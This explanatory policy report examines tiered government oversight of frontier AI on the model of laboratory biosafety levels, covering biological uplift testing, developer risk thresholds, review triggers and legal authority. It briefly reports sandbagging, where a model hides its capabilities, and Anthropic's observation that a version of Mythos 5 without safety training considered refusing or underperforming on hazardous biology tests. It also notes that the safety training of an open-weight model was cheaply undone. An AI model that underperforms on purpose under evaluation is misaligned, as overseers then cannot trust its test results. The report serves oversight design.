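# Tiered government oversight of frontier AI on the model of biosafety levels: early access and biological uplift testing

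## Background: biosafety levels, biological uplift and the proposal

Under proposals for tiered oversight of frontier AI, a public authority would examine the most capable AI models before their release, estimate how much each would help someone make a biological weapon, and set stricter conditions for models that would help more. Advocates model this approach on biosafety levels, the four grades of precautions that laboratories take when handling microorganisms. Laboratory scientists have worked under graded rules since the 1970s, while governments have tested AI models for only a few years, mostly with the developers' consent. Much of the debate is about how well the laboratory system would work for AI.

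### The four levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building requirements matched to the risk of the work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, whose sixth edition came out in 2020.

Each biosafety level (BSL) keeps the precautions of the one below and adds to them. At BSL-1, students in a teaching laboratory grow a harmless strain of gut bacteria on an open bench, with little more than lab coats, a sink and a ban on eating. A hospital laboratory that cultures *Salmonella* from a patient's sample works at BSL-2, where staff control who comes in and use a ventilated cabinet for any step that might release droplets. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so a laboratory that grows the bacteria to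 test for drug resistance works at BSL-3, behind two self-closing doors, with fans that draw air inward and a cabinet for every open culture. Research on live Ebola virus takes place at BSL-4, in a separate building or a sealed zone, where staff either wear suits with their own air supply or handle the virus only through the gloves of a closed cabinet.

Organisms also have risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, which people often confuse with biosafety levels. An organism's risk group depends on how badly it harms a healthy adult, how readily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. A biosafety level covers the laboratory's facilities and working practices. Expert bodies assign risk groups for a whole country. NIH publishes the list in the United States, and the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens keeps an equivalent one in Britain. Biosafety levels are set locally,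 with the lead scientist proposing one after a risk assessment and the institution's biosafety committee reviewing it.

An organism's risk group and biosafety level usually match, but they can differ depending on the task. NIH places HIV in Risk Group 3, yet a clinic may test patients' blood for it at BSL-2, because handling a tube of blood is less dangerous than growing the virus in bulk. The World Health Organization moved away from fixed levels in the 2020 edition of its biosafety manual, partly because readers had assumed that an organism's risk group determined the biosafety level.

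A government that copied this arrangement for AI would therefore need to judge both how dangerous the model's capabilities are (the equivalent of the risk group) and under what conditions the developer may store, test and release it (the equivalent of the biosafety level). A laboratory that orders a known bacterium can look up its risk group on an existing list, but nobody can classify a new AI model until somebody has tested it. The proposal therefore emphasises early access, in which a public evaluator can test a model before the developer releases it to the public or uses it internally.

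### What makes American laboratories comply

No American law requires every laboratory to follow the four biosafety levels. CDC and NIH publish their manual as guidance, and under federal rules a laboratory must follow it only if a grant, permit or contract makes it binding.

The government has more control over research that it funds. Since 1976 NIH has issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, and they now also cover synthetic genetic material. An institution that accepts NIH support for such research must apply the guidelines to all its research of this kind, including privately funded projects. It must also have an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution, to review experiments. NIH can restrict or withdraw funding if an institution breaks the guidelines. Many companies that take no NIH money follow the guidelines voluntarily,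 but NIH cannot require them to do so.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run under a 2002 statute, imposes legally binding requirements. It covers a closed list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one of them must register with the government, send the names of its staff to the FBI for a check against criminal and terrorism records, and admit federal inspectors. Holding a listed agent without registration is a crime. The requirements apply to anyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work.

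All three instruments were in this form in 2025. In May of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a stricter policy on dangerous pathogen research, and NIH opened a review of its own biosafety oversight. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that the order also renewed a rule that scientists on federal grants should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The new research policy followed in the summer of 2026. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, a newsletter essay, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and says that it forbids scientists to turn AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. On that description, the policy applies to laboratory scientists but not to the companies that train the models.

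"Biosafety levels for AI" could thus mean published advice, a condition of public funding, or a statute enforced by inspectors. The choice matters more for AI than it did for biology, because a funding condition reaches most academic laboratories through their federal grants but would have little effect on the leading AI developers, which rely on private capital and sales. Many people who hear the analogy picture a regime with registration and inspection, which is much closer to the Select Agent Program than to the biosafety levels.

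Biosafety levels and the AI proposal also address different kinds of danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosafety" for accidental exposure or release in legitimate research and "biosecurity" for the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents. A BSL-3 laboratory protects its staff and neighbours from mistakes, and its doors and fans work the same way whatever the scientist intends. The AI proposal mainly addresses deliberate misuse. According to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, the whole debate focuses too much on misuse. AI is bringing more people into advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that mean no harm, and more experiments by less prepared people will probably lead to more accidents.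 A test for weapons-related help would catch that problem only by chance.

### Models, uplift and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genetic sequences or whole genomes. According to Hopkins, a language model mostly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack with a known agent, while some design tools could also increase the maximum harm by helping to create an agent that existing medicines would not treat and surveillance would not detect. This distinction has begun to blur because language models can now operate design tools for their users.

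Biological uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful biological task with a model than with a baseline of other available tools, such as internet search. A model that repeats a textbook chapter therefore gives no uplift to someone who can find the textbook. Chan and colleagues define "capability uplift" more loosely, as the ability of AI systems to carry out complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. This definition describes the technology adequately but doesn't include a baseline for experimenters to measure against.

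Uplift also depends on who receives it. A beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, so Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. Specialists mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. States gain least in relative terms because they already employ experts, though even a small improvement could matter a good deal to a programme with money and staff. By pooling its members' skills, an organised group can turn information into a working capability more easily than an individual can.

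*Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that people who work on biological risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo. The Japanese cult killed 13 people on Tokyo trains in 1995 with sarin, a chemical nerve agent it had turned to after its attempts at biological weapons failed. It had money, premises and intent but lacked the skill. Uplift tests are meant to show whether a present-day model would supply that skill. No single figure can describe the effect for every user and task, and controlled studies so far find clearer gains in computer-based work than in laboratory work.

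Safeguards are measures that limit what users can obtain from a model. Developers change the model itself by removing hazardous material from its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. They also block suspicious questions with filters, check who holds an account and monitor what account holders do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes, which release advanced capabilities only to users whom the company has vetted. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that much of the information that helps a weapon-maker also helps someone developing a vaccine or an antidote. Blocking all biology questions would be simpler than these safeguards, but it would obstruct that beneficial work.

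An evaluator is whoever tests the model. Developers employ their own evaluators and also hire outside firms. Two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), test models for governments. CAISI took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026.

### The proposal and the people behind it

In its simplest form, the proposal has three parts. A government defines tiers of assessed biological risk, each with a fixed set of duties. A public body gets early access to a model and tests it to determine its tier. The developer's duties increase with the tier, so a model in the lowest tier can be released as usual, while one near the top might be released only to vetted users.

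A developer that tests its own model for hazards also profits from releasing it. Governments have information about threats that no company can obtain, such as intelligence on who is seeking biological weapons and what has stopped them so far.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the American biosafety levels and applied them to its own models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI could make it easier to develop biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, together with the security agencies and in partnership with developers. Hopkins supported this and urged CAISI to start from the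 worst outcomes, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them and design tests for those capabilities. She worried that dozens of expensive tests for every imaginable biological harm would use up the budget and divert attention to small risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's international *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* called for attention in broader terms, warning that a sophisticated attacker could use AI tools to design an agent considerably more dangerous than anything in nature.

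In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, applied the comparison with biosafety levels to government oversight. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began the series in October 2023, and the fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April. Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua University, published the official text of the meeting's statement in its notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories argue that in two years frontier systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. They call current safeguards fragile, especially on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

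They then ask the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test for biological uplift, for both experts and non-experts. They want tiered oversight modelled on BSL frameworks, with early access for the relevant authorities, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Until wider defences mature, they would restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions.

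The passage on tiers is one sentence long. It does not specify the number of tiers or what an authority may do about an alarming result. The same document goes further on cyberattacks, where the signatories want agreed thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. The biological section contains no equivalent demand. The document's overall direction could be read as supporting a statutory power to hold back a biologically dangerous model, but the biological section asks only for early access and a share in the judgement.

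Industry leaders moved some way in the same direction in June, when the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to make bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Semafor also reports that President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit frontier models for inspection voluntarily. The executives' support for laws against making bioweapons with AI does not commit them to supporting laws that let officials examine their models. Cooperation between governments has been unsteady. The US government blocked American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to a bdnews24.com report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

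In July, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked three specialists who should prevent AI from creating a bioweapon. They discussed company safeguards, institutional review boards and the Biological Weapons Convention, but by Wain-Hobson's account none called for government intervention. He thinks they were wrong not to, though he also doubts the size of the danger. The best-known case of AI-designed viruses drew on 14,266 genomes from one group of viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 designs that the researchers built worked. He points out that very little data would be available on the traits that would make an animal virus spread between people. This is a strong objection to claims about new pathogens from design tools, but it applies less to the concern that general-purpose models help people carry out work that experts already know how to do.

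Chan and colleagues (September 2026) favour responsibilities that grow in proportion to capability. They add that developers and policymakers have not yet agreed which capabilities create the greatest risk, and without that agreement nobody can say where the boundaries between tiers should be.

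## Writing the tiers and the triggers for review

A government drafting tiers for AI models could borrow most of the procedure of laboratory biosafety but little of its classification. The procedure sets out who assesses a risk, when, and what must happen as a result. The classification is based on decades of experience with particular organisms, and AI models have no such record. Leading developers have written their own scales, which differ in the users they cover, the kind of help defined as dangerous, and the baseline used to measure that help.

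### What carries over from the laboratory

The part of the biosafety system that carries over most easily to AI is the rule that duties get stricter as risk rises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control, so that once a model's test result passes a set threshold, its safeguards must meet a set standard. BSL-3 already sets such a standard for laboratories, and an inspector can check whether a lab's doors and airflow meet it.

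Assessment before work begins also carries over to AI, though it needs two deadlines, one before the developer's own staff use the model and one before the public does. Naming a responsible person carries over too. In a laboratory this is the lead scientist. At Anthropic it is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final finding on a model's risk, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the test report published with those models. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such a post in any detail, while three other companies mentioned a similar role.

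Outside inspection of frontier AI exists in a weak form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. Anthropic invited these evaluators, whereas a Select Agent laboratory must admit its inspectors.

The best-known objection to the analogy is that a developer discovers a model's hazards only after training it, with no list to consult. Biologists face a similar problem when they make organisms that appear on no list. Under the NIH guidelines, a scientist who alters a microbe starts from the parent's risk group and adjusts for the change. AI evaluators can do much the same with a model's predecessor. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, reports that Anthropic treated Opus 5 as past every threshold that earlier models had passed, and as short of those that Mythos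 had not passed, because Opus 5 and Mythos were about equally capable. This method works well only when the change from the parent is small. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, and that older industries built their safety rules by learning from accidents, which is not an acceptable way to learn about pandemics.

Copying is a harder problem because storing a model takes only a hard drive, whereas keeping a dangerous strain alive takes equipment and skill. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that an authority learns little from a safety test of one model about the altered versions that other people make from it. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. An evaluator can partly address this by trying to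 remove the safeguards first and assigning the tier based on what the model can then do. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, security against theft serves the same purpose as a laboratory's containment, though Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

A model's hazard also changes with its settings, its tools and its user. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more computing in parallel on each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company tests the Pro setting separately where the extra computing could change the risk. Chemists who examined Mythos 5 for Anthropic got more out of it the more they already knew. A biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. By the same reasoning,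 a tier should apply to a configuration (the model together with its tools, safeguards and permitted users), and a change in the configuration should prompt a new review. However, developers change configurations constantly, and no authority could test every combination.

The last difference is that biosafety levels guard mainly against accidents, while a model's safeguards must withstand people who keep trying new ways round them. Oversight of AI could borrow from the Select Agent Program, whose background checks address misuse and resemble the vetting in trusted access programmes. A less familiar problem is that a model, unlike a microbe, may perform worse because it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list "sandbagging", where an AI system conceals what it can do, among the reasons why AI needs more caution than older industries. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without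 its safety training considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, though the company thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions. A government could allow for this by setting each threshold some way below the capability it fears.

### The developers' ladders

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 followed biosafety levels only loosely. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were either too unreliable to be useful or offered nothing beyond what a search engine could provide. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above.

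Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, tests had not shown that the model reached the threshold for ASL-3, but the company could not rule it out. This approach put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, since doubt alone was enough to bring in the stricter protections.

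Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new policy as giving less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to overall assessments of risk, with regular Risk Reports covering all the company's models. Anthropic now uses the ASL label only for protections, as in "ASL-3 security controls", and uses separate names, CB-1 and CB-2, for what a model can do in chemistry and biology. This is close to the division between biosafety levels and risk groups, and it is clearer than the original scheme, in which one number stood for both protections and capabilities.

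A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to deploy them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the human expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to get from design to dissemination without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

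The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, where "novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had separate thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, for helping amateurs with known agents and helping experts with new agents. By September 2025 the company had replaced both with a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

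All these definitions turn on who gets help, what they get help with, and how they would have managed otherwise.

| Level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-3 (2023) | Anyone | Catastrophic misuse | Search engines, textbooks |
| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons | No explicit baseline |
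| Anthropic CB-2 (2026) | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy novel weapons, end to end | Recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI High (2025) | People with basic technical training | Create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical (2025) | An expert, or nobody | Develop a new threat, or complete the full cycle automatically | No explicit baseline |
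| Google DeepMind, single level (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | The company's own reference scenarios |

These similarly worded thresholds can classify the same model differently. CB-1 requires that a model help people spread an agent as well as produce it, so a model that helped only with production could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching CB-1. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm rather than assistance, which is closer to what a government cares about but requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

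The baseline makes the largest difference. For a given user and task, uplift can be written as:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 2 per cent chance of completing some harmful task with the tools of 2021, a 10 per cent chance with today's free models, and a 12 per cent chance with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points to the 2021 figure but only two to today's. A developer that compared each new model only with current tools could release a long series of models, each adding almost nothing to the one before, while the total danger multiplied. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies measure their risk against competitors' models, since standards could then fall across the whole industry. But as free models improve, a fixed 2021 baseline will eventually place every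 new model in the top tier, including those whose release changes nothing. A government would do best to publish both figures, using the comparison with 2021 to assign the tier and the comparison with current tools to judge what restricting the model would achieve.

The three companies' findings differ. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at High for biology and chemistry, and that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8, which it placed below CB-2. Google DeepMind placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did reach the company's alert threshold, which is set below the critical level, and the company took precautions with both models. Readers cannot tell from these labels whether Gemini models are less dangerous or whether Google DeepMind's critical level is higher.

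The policies don't make it easy to find out, either. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to act, and some companies weakened commitments between editions without explanation. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. It graded written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. It also found that a company adopting every best practice already in use among the twelve would score 54 per cent. Much of the vagueness is therefore avoidable, and a government could require better wording without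 waiting for new science.

Threshold definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but if its newest model is close to that threshold at the time, outsiders need to see both the old and new wordings and the model's result under each.

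### Tiers of access

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, propose a Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, whose three tiers govern who may use a model, whereas developers' own tiers set out what the developer must do as capability rises. Tier 1, for learning, covers deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability increases. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, for vetted purposes, through an interface that records what they do and lets the provider cut them off. Toh and Jain would also set a ceiling above Tier 3 that no developer should cross, whatever the access rules.

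A regulator would rate each system on four axes, and the highest rating would win:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

The capability axis is based on training compute, general benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities count most at the boundary of Tier 3. Autonomy is rated from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. A rating of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards Tier 3 even if its test scores are modest. The domain axis raises the tier of specialised systems in fields such as biological design. The fourth axis covers what the developer says the system is for and how well its safeguards have held up. A stated purpose can raise a tier but never lower it, so a developer could not get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

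Taking the maximum score prevents a low score on one axis from offsetting a high score on another. It also skews errors toward over-restriction, because a single mistaken high rating is enough to restrict a model. The scheme is too coarse for biology. Nearly every model that would concern a biosecurity official falls in Tier 3, which has no subdivisions, so a government would still need something like CB-1 and CB-2 to tell those models apart. The paper is more useful on who should assign the tiers. It compares self-assignment by developers, which is fast but unverified, with thresholds in statute, which are authoritative but slow, and favors an independent evaluation body that certifies tiers against published criteria.

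Marshall and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, assign tiers to users' requests. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three sets. Under their scheme, models should refuse the 249 most dangerous for all general users, answer the middle 149 only for verified scientists, and answer the remaining 144 for everybody. This resembles how biosafety levels vary by procedure, and it lets one model serve a schoolteacher and a virologist under different rules. However, it depends on safeguards that can tell the sets apart, and it offers no guidance on a model whose safeguards someone has removed. A government would want to set tiers for models first and include tiers for requests among the conditions it attaches.

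### Placing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5

Two Anthropic models released in 2026 show how the ladders work in practice. Mythos 5, released in June, is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, its public version, has the same weights and additional safeguards. Opus 5.5 followed in September as a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, and describes it as only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5.

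In the table below, only the first row reports a developer's own findings. The others are inferences from the evidence that Anthropic published.

| Ladder | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1; near the border of CB-2 but below it | CB-1; below CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High; Critical only on a loose reading of "enable" | High; Critical only on a loose reading of "enable" |
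| Google DeepMind | Probably at the critical level | Probably at the critical level |
| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The OpenAI row follows from the overlap between CB-1 and High. Whether either model is Critical depends on how much help counts as "enabling" an expert. If making an expert team faster and more likely to succeed is enough, Mythos 5 could reasonably be called Critical. If the model must supply something the team could not do without, the evidence does not show that it qualifies. The Google DeepMind row is the least certain, because the company uses its own scenarios and has placed some of its own strong models below the threshold.

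Both models belong in Tier 3 under Toh and Jain's scheme, but only Mythos 5 is restricted roughly as that tier would require. Opus 5.5 is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), and one customer left it working unattended for more than 18 hours, which suggests a high rating for autonomy. Anthropic relies on safeguards instead of restricting the whole model. Biology filters limit what most users can get, and organisations whose research suffers can apply to a verification programme for life scientists. A government writing tiers would have to decide whether filters on a public product can replace vetting its users.

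The finding on CB-2 is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", because CB-2 is a test of substitution. A model gives uplift if it lets a skilled team work faster and raises its chance of success, but it reaches CB-2 only if the team no longer needs the rare specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 probably gives uplift but probably can't substitute for most kinds of world-class expertise, though it allowed that substitution may now be possible in a few areas.

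The company's best evidence for a CB-2 finding came from a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. The exercise shows that specialist knowledge gave little advantage when every team had Mythos 5. It does not directly compare generalists using the model with specialists working alone, and with only three teams on each side, one or two talented people could have decided the result.

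Mythos 5 also led all the models tested at predicting whether altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble properly, and it stayed accurate when given misleading training data that made other models less accurate. Specialists who probed it for dangerous uses called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have gone to a consultant for.

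However, Anthropic also reported two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor judgement. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, even carried out plans in which it had detected flaws, and underestimated how errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic added that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, and that AI systems generally do worse in real use than on well-defined tests.

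Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The model's weakness at invention bears directly on CB-2, because the threshold concerns novelty. Its poor judgement is a less convincing defence, since the threshold assumes a well-resourced team, which would employ people to catch errors. Anthropic's remark that getting the best from the model takes scientific and technical expertise would reassure someone worried about novices, but CB-2 concerns people who can hire experts. The missing laboratory work doesn't favour either conclusion. On the published evidence, "just below" is a defensible reading of the definition, but another careful evaluator could have placed the model above the threshold. Anthropic itself called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

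Anthropic did not treat the model as an ordinary CB-1 case either. It gave Fable 5 new filters that pass advanced biology questions to an older model, and began a trusted access programme for the full capability. In effect, the company added a tier between its two official ones. That middle tier has since shifted. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use fields such as virology. Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and made its plans too elaborate. Opus 5.5 then received the same expanded safeguards as Fable. A statute with only two tiers would face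 the same pressure from models near the boundary, and it would be better to define the middle tier and its duties at the start than to improvise them later.

### What should start a review

The authority assigns a model's tier after examining it, so the rules also need a trigger, an observable fact that requires the authority to begin an examination. Each of the main candidates for a trigger is inaccurate in a different way.

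| Trigger | When it is available | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, specialised or later-modified models | Large models with little biological skill |
| Cheap screening test | Once a usable version exists | Practical skill that the questions don't cover; models that answer in an unexpected style | Models that know facts but cannot guide work |
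| Developer's notice | As soon as the developer suspects something | Models from careless or secretive developers | Minor updates from cautious ones |
| Classified benchmark | After the authority has access | Hazards that officials did not foresee | Models strong on the tested tasks but weak elsewhere |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word-fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, unlike a test score.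 But methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Toh and Jain would therefore use compute to set a model's minimum rating and never to show that a model is safe.

Compute is also a poor predictor of a model's biological capabilities. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, although Mowshowitz suspects it is the smaller model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, its best mid-range model, gives only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons. A compute threshold low enough to be safe could send models like Sonnet 5 to a full examination that finds little.

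Scores on screening tests mislead near a fixed threshold, although the tests look more direct. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of illustrated virology questions, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also scored more than twice the expert average, so the test no longer separates models that need a full examination from those that don't. On a longer virology task, where Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Mythos 5 is stronger by most other measures, but it scored lower because it gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. If a score above 0.80 on that task had been the only trigger, an authority would have examined Opus 4.7 and let the newer Mythos 5 through.

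A developer's notice can arrive earliest because its staff see the model first, but it depends on the judgement of the party with most to lose from a delay. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed. Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026, and by 11 November Anthropic had released version 5.1 and then version 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. If each version in such a series is only slightly better than the last, none may count as significant, and the rule can miss their combined improvement. The authority would close this gap by measuring every new model against the last one it fully examined, even if others came out in between.

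If a benchmark is classified, developers cannot train on its questions, and officials can draw on intelligence that companies lack. Keeping the questions out of training does not require state secrecy. For two of its tests, Anthropic used unpublished genetic data from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. On one of these tests, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at predicting how well unfamiliar sequences would perform. But with a classified test, outside scientists could not check the quality of the questions, and a developer would not know before submission whether its model was likely to pass. A classified test also cannot be the first trigger for review, because the authority must already have the model to run it.

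These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. The authority could open a file before training finishes, based on a compute figure or a developer's notice. It would then use several cheap tests to decide how deep the examination should go, reserving a classified set for models that score highly or behave oddly. At the first stage any single trigger should be enough, because an unnecessary short review takes only a few days and missing a model could do far more harm. A full examination takes scarce specialists, so the authority can reasonably ask for agreement between several kinds of evidence, while keeping the right to examine any model that worries it for a reason the rules don't list. Changes after release would need the same treatment, because new tools, a setting that uses much more computing, or weaker filters can each alter the risk without further training.

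## Obtaining legal authority

A trigger leads to a review only if the developer hands over the model. In early December 2026, no federal statute required American developers to do so, and government testers saw only the models that companies chose to share. Yet the Commerce Department had forced one model off the market that summer, after giving its developer 90 minutes to act. The possible sources of authority differ in whether they cover biology, compel access, or can stop a release, and in what happens to a developer that refuses.

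### Agreements and pledges

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in 2024, promising access to major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that officials had also renegotiated the existing partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

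The agreements are voluntary but give the government a good deal of access. They cover capabilities and risks that bear on national security. NIST does not single out biology, but the Action Plan lists biological weapons among the risks to be tested. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

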